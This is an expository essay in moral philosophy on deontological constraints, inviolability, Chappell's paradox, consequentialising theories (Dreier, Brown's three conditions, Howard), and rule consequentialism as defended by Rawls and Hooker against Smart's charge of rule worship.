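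Some deontologists go further and say that wrongs can't add up, because no single person suffers the combined wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this reply has implausible consequences. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and you can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think that turning it is permissible, and better than not turning it. But no single person suffers the five deaths either, so if wrongs don't add up for this reason, neither do harms, and there is no reason to save the five rather than the one. Deontologists have a stronger position if they accept that harms add up but deny that this settles whether Anna may kill.

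They must then explain why her reason not to kill the stranger isn't simply outweighed by the value of saving two other people. The encyclopedia suggests that they need something like the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a protected reason, which both counts in favour of an act and excludes some of the reasons against it. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret treats her colleagues' entertainment as no reason to tell it, rather than weighing it against the promise. A constraint might exclude the benefits of killing in the same way. This describes quite well how constraints work, but a utilitarian will want to know why saving two lives should be excluded as a reason in the way that entertaining colleagues is.

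### Inviolability

Kamm and Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, tried to explain this by appealing to the status of the people whom constraints protect. According to Kamm, if morality allowed Anna to kill the stranger to prevent two murders, every person would be less inviolable, including the two she saved. *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability* (Richardson, 2008) quotes Kamm as writing that "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so." A murderer who ignores the constraint harms his victim but leaves the status intact, because it consists in what others are permitted to do to people, not in what happens to them.

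This is a clever answer to the paradox. Anna can't protect anyone's inviolability by killing the stranger, because if killing him were permissible, nobody would be inviolable. She could reduce the number of murders by killing him, but she couldn't increase anyone's inviolability.

Richardson thinks that the claim, stated so baldly, comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is almost as if morality gave us the status of "being protected from consequentialism". We need to know what inviolability consists in apart from the rule that others mustn't minimise violations by violating us. He also asks why, if inviolability is a good, a consequentialist couldn't count it among the goods to promote. Kamm can reply that no act of Anna's could increase it, but this makes it more pressing to say what inviolability is.

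Critics also doubt that being inviolable is the only status worth having. In *The Coptown Case*, Binder (2015) denies that inviolability gives anyone more dignity than having her welfare counted in the utilitarian calculation. If Anna may kill the stranger, people are easier to sacrifice, but they also have a stronger claim to rescue, or become more *saveable*, as Kagan has put it. The two victims might well think that a morality that requires Anna to leave them to the murderers shows them too little respect.

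Even if inviolability is the higher status, it doesn't follow that we have it, just as the fact that immortality would be good doesn't show that we are immortal. Nagel admitted that it is curious to argue that people have certain rights because they would be worse off without them, but he thought such an argument might be legitimate in ethics, where we can't check our beliefs about status against some further fact. McNaughton and Rawling challenge any defence of this kind because it bases the constraint on the value of a status. They think, with Ross, that the right needs no such support.

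### Chappell's new paradox

Richard Yetter Chappell raises another difficulty in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, which asks what a bystander should hope for while Anna decides whether to kill the stranger. On the view he calls quiet deontology, the constraint applies only to Anna, and everyone else should hope that she kills the stranger. On robust deontology, bystanders should hope that she respects the constraint. He thinks robust deontology fits better with the idea of inviolable dignity, since it would be strange for people who believe in it to be privately glad when someone uses a person as a means.

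He then argues that the robust view is inconsistent. Suppose that five murderers are about to kill one victim each, and compare four things that could happen:

| Outcome | What the agent does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which saves the five | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway | 6 |
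| Six Killings | Commits a pointless murder, like the other five murderers | 6 |

Let 1 be the strength of our preference against one ordinary murder. Robust deontologists prefer Five Killings, in which the agent doesn't kill and five murders take place, to One Killing to Prevent Five. But once the agent has killed the one, we should want very strongly for the rescue to succeed, because five further murders depend on it. So One Killing to Prevent Five is better by much more than 1 than Failed Prevention, in which the agent kills the one and the five are murdered anyway. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, since a killing meant to save lives is no worse than a pointless one. Five Killings is therefore better than Six Killings by much more than 1. But those two outcomes differ by only one ordinary murder, so the strength of the preference between them should be 1.

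A robust deontologist could avoid the problem by saying that killing to save others is far worse than killing for no reason, but that is hard to believe. She could also refuse, as Foot would, to put respecting a constraint and preventing deaths on one scale of preference. This reply is more natural for someone who thinks that the right doesn't depend on the good, but she still has to say what she hopes Anna will do.

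The quiet view is consistent, and in one way familiar. Many people think that a mother should save her own child from drowning rather than two strangers, but they don't think that a passer-by has to hope that she does. Duties to one's children differ from constraints, though, because a mother's duty comes from her relationship with her child, while the stranger's protection is supposed to come from something about him that everyone can see. Kamm could reply that inviolability concerns what people may do and has no implications for what they should hope, but that would make the status less impressive than it first seemed. Chappell overstates the case when he says that we should want others to reject deontology, because people who set out to break constraints for the greater good will often be mistaken about the results. But he does show that defenders of constraints have to give up something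 that most of them would like to keep.

### What a constraint could rest on

Some deontologists explain constraints by starting from the agent. Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagines that you have had a car accident on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. The only person nearby has locked herself in her bathroom in fear, and you could make her lend you her car by twisting her grandchild's arm. If you did, you would have to aim at the child's pain, and twist harder if he didn't cry out. Nagel thinks this explains why twisting his arm seems wrong even though your friends' injuries are much worse. Critics find the focus on one's own aims narcissistic, since it seems to justify avoiding wrongdoing oneself while the world gets worse.

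Others start from the victim's right not to be used, or from rules that everyone could accept. On these views, if Anna kills the stranger, he can complain that she wronged him in particular, whereas the murderers' victims have their main complaint against the murderers. Utilitarians find it harder to explain why some wrongs are wrongs *to* somebody.

The difference may not matter to the people whom constraints are meant to protect. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* considers pairs of cases in which a driver, Maria, either saves herself instead of Wilfred or runs him over. Most people judge these very differently, though Wilfred dies in both. *Replacing unfortunate norms* goes further, warning that our intuitions about which acts are "wrong" may follow a pattern that makes little sense to care about. These doubts have some force against the distinction between killing and letting die, but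 less against promises, since most people who discover that a friend has deceived them mind the deception as well as its effects.

Calling an act "wrong in itself" doesn't commit a deontologist to insisting, without further explanation, that it is just wrong, though a utilitarian may say she will eventually have to do so whatever she proposes. The phrase concerns what Kagan calls the factors. As with the theft of the boat, a contractualist or a rule consequentialist can say that killing the stranger is wrong in itself and still explain why.

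Ross does stop there, since he found it self-evident that promises bind us. But a utilitarian who treats her principle as the foundation of morality has to stop somewhere as well. If asked why a stranger's pain matters, she can say that it is bad for the stranger. If asked why that gives anyone else a reason to help, she can only appeal to something like Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence. Ross also accepted a duty to help others, so he and Sidgwick stop at the same place on that question.

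Utilitarianism's advantage is that it leaves fewer principles unexplained. Ross lists seven duties without explaining why there are seven or how they weigh against each other. If two theories explain our convictions equally well, the simpler one is more believable. But these theories disagree about whether to keep a promise when keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001. Someone who is sure that the promise should be kept has no reason to prefer a simple explanation of a verdict she rejects.

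## Counting wrong acts as bad outcomes

Ross thought that you should keep a promise even if keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001. This judgment seems incompatible with consequentialism, but some consequentialists think you can accept both if you count a broken promise as bad in itself when you rank outcomes. On their view, Ross's judgment rules out only rankings that give a broken promise no weight of its own.

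Philosophers call this move consequentialising a theory. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, traces it to a simple recipe that the philosopher James Dreier published in 1993. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Find whatever the theory counts against an act, such as its being a breach of promise.
2. Treat the occurrence of such an act as a bad feature of the outcome.
3. Decide how bad it is, so that the acts the theory permits always have the best outcomes.
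4. Tell everyone to bring about the best outcome.

Suppose Ross's follower counts a broken promise as a loss of 50 units. Keeping the promise still scores 1,000, but breaking it scores 951 instead of 1,001, so she maximises the good by keeping it. If breaking it would do somebody 1,100 units of good, it would score 1,050 and she should break it. Ross also allowed that a large enough difference might justify breaking a promise. Someone who thinks that no gain could justify it can count the loss as infinite.

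An obvious complaint is that breaking a promise is the act itself, not a result of it. In 1966 Andrew Oldenquist replied that we can describe almost any act as the result of an earlier one, so that lying is a result of speaking in a certain way. Baumann objects that this comes close to redefining the word "consequence". Most consequentialisers now follow Dreier, who thinks that "I have told a lie" describes a consequence of lying, though not one that lying causes. He compares this to a badminton player who values her practice partly for the fitness it brings and partly because practising is itself part of a good life for her. In this wider sense, an act's outcome is everything that will be true if the person performs it, including that she performed it. A utilitarian can accept this sense without changing any of her verdicts, since the bare fact that someone broke a promise doesn't affect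 anyone's well-being.

### One broken promise to prevent two

Counting wrong acts as bad outcomes runs into trouble when breaking one promise would prevent others from being broken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think that he should keep his promise. But if every broken promise counts as 50 units of badness, Abe's breach adds 50 and the other two add 100, so on this method he ought to break it. The result is the same for any other figure, because two breaches are always twice as bad as one.

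Giving Abe's promise extra weight doesn't help either. If his breach counts as a loss of 150 and everyone else's as a loss of 50, he should keep his promise. But Bert should then break his own promise if that would stop Abe from breaking his, since the loss would be 50 instead of 150. A theory on which each of them should keep his own promise would have to rank Abe's breach as worse than Bert's and Bert's as worse than Abe's, which is impossible in a single ranking.

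Consequentialisers solve this by giving each person a ranking of his own. Suppose that a person's own breach costs 150 on his ranking, and anyone else's costs 50:

| What happens | Abe's ranking | Bert's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only Abe breaks his promise | −150 | −50 |
| Bert and Carl break theirs | −100 | −200 |
| Only Bert breaks his promise | −50 | −150 |
| Abe and Carl break theirs | −200 | −100 |

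Abe has to choose between the first two rows and Bert, in the corresponding position, between the last two. Each does best on his own ranking by keeping his promise. With these figures the constraint isn't absolute, since Abe should break his promise if that would prevent four other breaches. He would also do best on his ranking by breaking a promise today if that would prevent two breaches of his own next year. Consequentialisers who want to forbid this too, such as Jennie Louise, make the ranking relative to the time of the choice as well as to the person.

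Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can take a consequentialist form. Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, concludes that all moral theories already count as consequentialist, and that the remaining question is whether value is agent-neutral or agent-relative. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, likewise held that it is better to focus on the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories than on the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

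It isn't obvious, though, what the columns in the table measure. They don't show what is good for Abe, since keeping a promise may ruin him, or what is good overall, since two broken promises are worse than one. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, quotes Mark Schroeder's reaction to talk of what is good "relative to" someone: "This is where I get lost." A common answer is that one outcome is better relative to Abe if he ought to prefer it. Dreier points out that I may reasonably prefer my children's safety to yours while you reasonably prefer the reverse. It is less clear that Abe ought to prefer two promises broken by other people to one broken by him. Some consequentialisers argue that he should, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, and Abe ought to blame himself more for breaking his word than for letting two other people break theirs.

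### Brown's three conditions

If every theory could take a consequentialist form, consequentialism would be empty. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that some can't, even on a definition that he tries to make as generous to the consequentialiser as possible. He defines "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise. Consequentialism can still be false on this definition, because there may be no one thing that we ought always to maximise. Brown compares this to the eighteenth-century theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. "Burning releases the substance that burning releases" sounds trivial, but it is false because there is no such substance.

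In Brown's model, a choice consists of a person and a finite set of possible worlds, any of which she can bring about. A moral theory sorts the worlds in each choice into right and wrong ones. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all worlds on which the right options in every choice are the ones ranked highest. Brown proves that this is so exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

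- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is never right in any choice where *x* is available.

A consequentialist theory meets all three. If everyone has the same ranking, everyone gets the same verdicts. A finite set of options always has a highest-ranked member. And if *x* and *y* are both available in some choice and only *x* is at the top, then *x* ranks above *y*, so *y* can't be at the top of any choice in which *x* is available.

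The proof in the other direction builds a ranking from the verdicts. Brown counts *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is right in a choice between just those two. Since at least one of them must be right, this compares every pair. He then has to show that the ranking is transitive. Suppose that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then *x* is right and *z* is wrong in a choice between those two, so by dominance *z* is also wrong when all three are available. If *y* were right in that three-way choice, then by dominance *z* would be wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*, but it is right there. So *y* is wrong in the three-way choice. The same reasoning about *x* and *y* shows that *x* is wrong there too. No option is then right, which the second condition rules out.

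Abe's promise fails the first condition. If Abe and Bert could each choose between a world where only Abe breaks a promise and a world where only Bert does, Abe ought to choose the second and Bert the first. Brown considers the reply that they do have a common aim, in the way that two runners both aim to win the race. He makes this precise by imagining a single ranking of pairs, each consisting of a world and a person. Such a ranking has to place Abe's pairs above or below Bert's, but nobody's duties depend on those comparisons. So if one such ranking fits the theory, many do, and none of them is *the* good. A consequentialiser may find this a weak objection, because all the rankings that fit agree about every choice that anyone could face. It is harder to avoid Brown's broader conclusion that such a theory gives each person something different to maximise.

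Theories with absolute prohibitions may fail the second condition. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen describes David, who forgot that he had promised to phone his wife at exactly five o'clock and promised to phone a friend at the same time. If it is always wrong to break a promise, David will act wrongly whatever he does.

Suikkanen finds five ways of building such dilemmas into a broadly consequentialist theory. One is to hold that the outcomes of David's two phone calls are incomparable in value, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, and that an act is permissible only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. Neither call is then permissible. But suppose that promise-keeping and sparing people pain are incomparable in general, and a demon threatens to give your friend 20 years of agony if you keep your promise to meet her at a café.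 This would also be a dilemma, and nobody thinks it is. A consequentialiser can say that the two values are incomparable only in some cases, but then it is unclear what supports this, other than that it yields the dilemmas she wants. Suikkanen thinks that all five methods either produce dilemmas where there are none or rely on unsupported assumptions. Dreier prefers to say that theories with dilemmas aren't plausible, and Brown also finds dilemmas hard to believe.

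The dominance condition excludes a less exotic view. Brown imagines a utilitarian who permits any option with at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available, and gives her two choices:

| Options (total well-being) | Lowest permitted total | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

In the first choice, the world with 100 must rank above the world with 80, since choosing 100 is right and choosing 80 is wrong. In the second choice, choosing either is right, so the two worlds must rank equally. No single ranking can do both. Brown concludes that for this utilitarian there is no such thing as the good, meaning only that there is nothing she thinks we must always maximise. She can still call well-being good in the ordinary sense.

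Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism, which lets people sacrifice their own well-being for a smaller benefit to others, fails the same condition. It permits an act if it produces the greatest total well-being, or the greatest total for everyone except the agent. Suppose that only two people exist, and you can give 1 unit of well-being to each of you, only to the other person, or only to yourself. Giving it only to the other person is right, and giving it only to yourself is wrong. If you can no longer benefit both of you, giving it to yourself becomes right, even though you could still give it to the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this theory as consequentialist because only the ranking of outcomes matters, although the theory uses two rankings. Brown would not, because he requires a single ranking. His theorem therefore shows only which theories fit his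 definition, and philosophers who use a looser one can count more theories as consequentialist. Brown thinks the limits are good news for consequentialists anyway, because consequentialism would have no content if it excluded nothing.

### A neutral ranking that supports constraints

Dreier, Portmore and Brown disagree about whether a theory with a ranking for each person is really consequentialist, but they agree that a theory with a single neutral ranking can't accommodate constraints. Nathan Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that it can if the outcomes, rather than the ranking, vary from person to person.

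He starts from theories on which we should judge an act by the results the agent expects. In his example, aliens are about to destroy the world and the reporter Lois Lane can make one phone call, either to Superman or to Clark Kent, a colleague who, unknown to her, is Superman. Suppose that Superman's arrival is worth 10 and Clark Kent's 1, and that there is a 99 per cent chance that the one she phones will turn up and a 1 per cent chance that the other will. Calling Superman then has an expected value of 9.91, and calling Clark Kent 1.09. The same man would come either way, but from her point of view these are different outcomes with different values, so phoning Clark would be a mistake.

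Howard thinks the difference between "I" and a name can matter in the same way. Suppose you are in a queue for a grocery prize and see a woman in the next queue who looks as if she needs it more. You think it would be better if she got it, until you realise you are looking in a mirror. "She gets the prize" and "I get the prize" describe the same event, but you had good reason to treat them as different outcomes. Only you can think of that event as "I get the prize".

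If we apply this to Abe, his options are "I break my promise" and "Bert and Carl break theirs". Bert's are "I break my promise" and "Abe and Carl break theirs". Howard, whose own example is about killing, uses one ranking for everybody and puts every outcome of the "I" kind at the bottom. So Abe and Bert should each keep their promise. There is no contradiction, because the outcome Abe thinks of as "I break my promise" is never among Bert's options. Bert can only choose whether Abe breaks a promise, which ranks higher.

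This doesn't refute Brown's theorem, which assumes that two people can face the same options. Brown conceded that his first condition would have no force if they couldn't. But Howard shows that a consequentialist can accept constraints without the puzzling notion of goodness relative to a person, and explains what the consequentialist has to accept instead. A policymaker who adds up everyone's gains and losses will see only "Abe breaks his promise", so her sum leaves out the special badness of the first-person outcome. Bystanders should likewise prefer one killing to two, as on the view that Chappell called quiet deontology.

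It also seems strange that a killing should be worse when someone thinks of it as "mine". Howard replies that this is a strange feature of constraints, not of his theory. He argues that anyone who accepts that it is always wrong to kill has to understand this as a rule against killing *by me*, or it won't tell her what to do when somebody will be killed either way. That seems right, so deontologists can't easily use the oddity against him. But he gives no independent reason to think that first-person killings are worse. He works out how outcomes would have to be ranked if consequentialism and the constraint were both true, and says that people confident of both may treat the result as a discovery.

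### Three reasons for consequentialising

What a consequentialiser needs to show depends on her purpose. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder complains that philosophers have conflated three different arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names three corresponding kinds of consequentialiser.

Earnest consequentialisers want a better moral theory. They agree with utilitarians that the ranking of outcomes determines what we should do, but they think utilitarians rank outcomes wrongly, so they change the ranking to fit the verdicts of common sense. They don't have to match every verdict. Suppose an earnest consequentialiser thinks that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. She has to give up one of these beliefs, and she chooses between them by reflective equilibrium.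 Brown's theorem is no great threat to her, since she can reject a theory that can't be put in consequentialist form.

Whether the new theory is better depends on what is lost by adopting it. A contractualist who consequentialises her theory gains the idea that we may always bring about the best outcome, though Foot and Hurley question that idea's appeal. She may lose the idea that made her a contractualist. Andrew Schroeder doesn't see how anyone could show her that the change is worthwhile. He also expects her to resist the new ranking of outcomes, on which her own lie today is far worse than an equally harmful lie that somebody else tells.

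Others consequentialise to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty. In later work Dreier argues that two theories with all the same verdicts are one theory in two notations, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. Suppose you follow Rawls in saying that equality makes an act right without making its outcome good, while I say that it makes the act right by making the outcome good. Dreier thinks we would soon realise that we don't disagree. This argument can't be combined with the earnest one, because a theory can't improve on another if the two are the same.

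Dreier's claim is plausible about equality, but in other cases two theories agree in their verdicts and differ in substance. John Gay thought that we should promote human happiness because God wills it, and Bentham thought that we should promote it whether or not God wills it. If Gay became convinced that God willed suffering, he would have to conclude that causing suffering was right, whereas the same belief would give Bentham no reason to change his view of what is right.

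It is also doubtful that calling an outcome "best" just means that we ought to choose the act that leads to it. Philosophers who disagree about whether Professor Procrastinate ought to accept the book review can agree about how good every outcome is, so they must disagree about something else.

The third motive is practical. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when people lack information. Suppose Abe can't remember whether he promised not to do something, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he did. If breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50 units, a 40 per cent risk of breaking one counts as a loss of 20, so he may do it if he expects it to do more than 20 units of good. Ross's list of duties contains no such method. An absolute prohibition is harder to handle this way, because if violating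 it counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-million chance of violating it is an infinite expected loss. Brown's limits matter to philosophers with this motive because they need the numbers to give the right verdicts, even though they don't believe the numbers explain why anything is wrong.

### Is it wrong because it is bad, or bad because it is wrong?

E. F. Carritt and Ross argued that even if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad only because breaking promises is wrong, so consequentialists can't explain the wrongness by counting broken promises as bad. Hurley describes how a consequentialised theory can make this mistake. Somebody decides which acts are right, ranks the outcomes to match, and then says that the right act is the one with the best outcome. This is true, but the ranking has become an "explanatory fifth wheel" because it doesn't explain why the act is right.

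Consequentialisers with the second or third motive can admit this, since they never meant to explain anything, but an earnest consequentialiser can't. She can defend Portmore's premise about reasons, which Hurley disputes, by saying that people always act to bring something about, even if only the act itself. She can also argue that Abe's special responsibility for his own promises explains why he should prefer to keep his word, without assuming that breaking it would be wrong.

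Christopher Howard objects that this gives the wrong explanation. Suppose that the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks that if you refuse, your reason should be that the sixth person has a kind of value that forbids you to use her, not that you want to avoid doing wrong yourself. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, similarly argues that it is difficult to accept both constraints of this kind and a theory that grounds all reasons in value.

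The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a good reply on the consequentialiser's behalf, which is that one fact can explain another through an intermediate step. The sixth person is an end in herself, so you owe her respect. You therefore ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her, and that makes killing her wrong. Your preference needn't be about your own hands. But in this version respect for persons is the fundamental explanation, and the ranking of outcomes is the intermediate step. The encyclopedia still counts the theory as consequentialist, because it classifies theories by what makes acts right and not by the deeper rationale. In Kagan's terms, the theory is consequentialist about the factors, at least in form, and Kantian at the foundation.

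### Kantianising

The same procedure works with other theories as the starting point. Suppose Kantians hold that an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity. To "Kantianise" utilitarianism, we add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness. The result is a Kantian theory with all of Bentham's verdicts. We could do the same with the will of God. More generally, if one theory bases rightness on a feature *F* and another on *G*, we can give the first theory the second's verdicts by claiming that the acts with *F* are exactly the acts with *G*, if this is possible.

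Hurley has a recipe for "deontologising" that mirrors Dreier's. He takes whatever a consequentialist thinks makes outcomes better or worse and treats it as a reason for or against performing an act. Egoism then becomes the theory that your best reasons for acting all come from your own advantage. Few people would conclude that egoists are therefore deontologists. By the same reasoning, being able to rewrite Ross's theory as a ranking of outcomes is no evidence that Ross was a consequentialist.

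An earnest consequentialiser may answer that her recipe has an advantage over the others because there is something uniquely attractive about letting outcomes determine what is right. If so, that attraction supports her view, and the recipe adds no further support. Benjamin Sachs also points out that a deontologist can use the finished ranking. Once consequentialisers have shown that Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise, Ross can agree that Abe may always do what leads to the outcome he ought to prefer, and still hold that Abe's obligation comes from the promise.

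Hurley raises another objection to the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected. If a right is by its nature a limit on what others may do to you to make the world better, then someone who counts respect for rights as a good has already accepted that limit, and she can't use the value of respecting rights as a reason to ignore it.

A utilitarian therefore gains little by pointing out that nearly everyone can be described as maximising something. To find out what a theory rests on, we have to ask why it ranks outcomes as it does. If we ask Ross's follower why a broken promise counts as a loss of 50 units and not 5, she can only tell us that she would break a promise for a gain of 51 but not for a gain of 49. Her figure is based on her judgements about what to do, like the scale of "utility" that Sen described, on which somebody has already decided how much each person's gain matters.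 A traditional utilitarian can explain why she ranks 1,001 above 1,000 without mentioning what anyone ought to do, because the figures describe how well people's lives are going. But her ranking also leads to the verdict about the promise that Ross found unbelievable, and she can't avoid that verdict by subtracting 50 units for the breach unless she can say whose life the breach makes worse.

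## Using the utilitarian test on rules instead of acts

A utilitarian who applies her test to the practice of promising instead of the single act can agree with Ross that you should keep the promise, without assigning any negative value to the breach itself. As early as 1712, the Irish philosopher George Berkeley wrote that the public good should guide us when we frame general moral laws, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), he was arguably the first rule consequentialist.

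### Rawls on punishment and promises

Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) defends utilitarianism against two standard objections, one about punishment and one about promises. He thought that critics who raise these objections overlook the difference between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. A practice, in his sense, is an activity whose rules define its roles, moves and penalties, such as a game or a trial.

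Suppose a boy asks his father why J is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father says that it protects everybody. The first answer justifies J's punishment by his past act. Retributivists reason this way because they think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The second answer justifies jailing people by its future results, as utilitarians do. Rawls thinks these two kinds of reason don't conflict, because a judge should give the first and a legislator the second.

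E. F. Carritt objected that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man during a wave of cruel crimes if everyone would think him guilty and the hanging would deter others. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", in which senior officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think it serves society. Nobody could easily check the officials. People wouldn't know whether a convict was guilty, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Punishment deters because people know the penalties for certain acts, but telishment would be like a shop where the prices change at random. Rawls concludes that a utilitarian justification for it is "most unlikely".

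Rawls's argument is convincing about a standing institution that people know about, but Carritt's official could act once and in secret. Rawls can reply that no sensible institution would authorise him to do so. A utilitarian who applies her test to acts will agree, and then ask whether the official should exceed his authority.

Some utilitarians had answered Ross by saying that every broken promise damages a valuable practice. Ross replied that one breach may do little damage, and that a promise binds even when nobody else knows of it, as when one of two men dying alone makes a promise to the other. Rawls accepts that the damage can't explain the obligation. He argues that people make promises to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits, so that others can plan. If "it was best on the whole" were an acceptable excuse, promising would lose its point. A utilitarian legislator would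 therefore reject this excuse, though she might excuse someone when keeping a promise would have extremely severe results. Rawls thinks that a person who offers the general excuse doesn't understand what a promise is. He compares this person to a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, and who must be joking.

Philosophers miss this, he suggests, because they think of all rules as summaries of past decisions. Someone might decide several times that it does more good not to tell a dying person the truth, and make this a rule. They can set the rule aside in an unusual case, since it only records what usually works. The rules of a practice are different because the acts they govern can't exist without them. For example, without the rules of baseball, someone running towards a bag on the ground couldn't be stealing a base.

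On this account, utilitarianism is the criterion for selecting practices within a larger system, and the rules of each practice determine what judges and promisors ought to do. Rawls allows that one might call the utilitarian reason more fundamental, because the legislator's office is more fundamental than the judge's. He doesn't argue for the utilitarian principle itself, and says that his distinction strengthens utilitarianism whether or not utilitarianism is completely defensible.

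The argument has limited reach. Rawls thinks that practices define relatively few of the acts in moral life, and killing, for example, would be possible without any rules about it. Even with promises, knowing the rules may not settle what to do. A batter who can't have a fourth strike can still walk off the field. Similarly, someone who says, "I know the practice doesn't excuse me, but I'm breaking my promise because it will do more good," isn't confused about promising. To show that he acts wrongly, we need the further claim that rules determine which acts are wrong.

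### Hooker's version

Brad Hooker tests rules instead of acts across the whole of morality. In his *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

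Internalising a rule means acquiring the motives that go with it as well as the belief, so the calculation includes the time and effort of teaching it and any reassurance people get from knowing that others accept it. Hooker considers new generations because a code of religious equality shouldn't be rated lower for the difficulty of re-educating bigots. He requires an overwhelming majority (he has suggested 90 per cent) to internalise the code, because a society in which everyone kept the rules would have no use for rules about punishment. The code need not be in force anywhere, whereas Rawls was writing about practices that people take part in.

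In Ross's example, keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do 1,001. Hooker compares codes of rules rather than these two figures. One code lets people break promises whenever this does more good, and a stricter code lets them do so only to prevent a disaster. People who had learned the first code would break this promise and do one more unit of good. They would also break many others after wrongly convincing themselves that it was for the best, and since everyone would know this, nobody could rely on a promise. If this gives the stricter code the higher expected value, it is wrong to break Ross's promise, because losing one unit of good isn't a disaster. If breaking a minor promise were the only way to save a life, Hooker would require you to break it.

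### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, thought it irrational to follow a rule in a case like Ross's. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines a rule that gives the best results 99 per cent of the time. It makes sense to follow it when we are in a hurry or likely to be biased. But if we have worked out the consequences, trust our impartiality and know that breaking the rule this time will prevent some misery, he calls keeping it "superstitious rule-worship".

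Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanack, which saves sailors from calculating their position from the original astronomical data. Smart points out that the almanack and the full calculation always agree, whereas moral rules have exceptions. If the almanack were right only 99 per cent of the time, a navigator who had done the full calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to follow the almanack.

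Smart applies this to a secret promise. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, Smart realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's trust in promises. Smart thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital. He admits, however, that he would probably keep his word in practice, and that it would be rational for others to condemn him if they found out he had broken it.

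Hooker's rule about disasters protects him from the charge that he would let terrible things happen for the sake of a rule. If the hospital needed the money to save lives, he could perhaps agree with Smart. But if it would do only somewhat more good than the jockey club, he has to say that Smart should keep the promise, which is the kind of case Smart had in mind. Smart's comparison assumes that moral rules are only a means to an end, as an almanack is for a navigator who wants to find his position. Hooker can resist the comparison only if morality isn't a search for whichever act does the most good.

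Other objections concern rules that most people ignore. Suppose the best code asks everyone to make a large sacrifice for the environment, but nobody else makes it, and your sacrifice alone would achieve nothing. According to Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Portmore objected that you would have no sufficient reason to obey the code. Parfit replied that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good.

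### Would the best rules collapse into one?

Replies like Parfit's are open to another objection. If the code can have an exception for pointless sacrifices, it could also have one for Ross's promise, since people who followed the amended rule would do one more unit of good. The same reasoning applies to every case in which following a rule does not have the best results. With all these exceptions, the code would require exactly the acts that act utilitarianism requires, and the rules would be an unnecessary complication. A shorter version of the objection is that the best code contains only one rule, to maximise the good.

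This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks codes by what would happen if people complied with them perfectly. Hooker ranks them by what would happen if people internalised them, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference:

| | Value once people accept it | Cost of teaching it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, simple and undemanding | *n* | 1 | *n* − 1 |
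| Code B, complicated and demanding | *n* + 5 | 7 | *n* − 2 |

Code B does more good once people have learned it, but Code A is better overall. Long lists of exceptions also give people excuses when they are tempted and make it harder to trust anyone. The single rule to maximise the good has another problem. Hooker doubts that anyone could teach people to care about strangers as strongly as they care about their families. Making them impartial might require weakening their feelings for everyone, which would leave a rather apathetic world.

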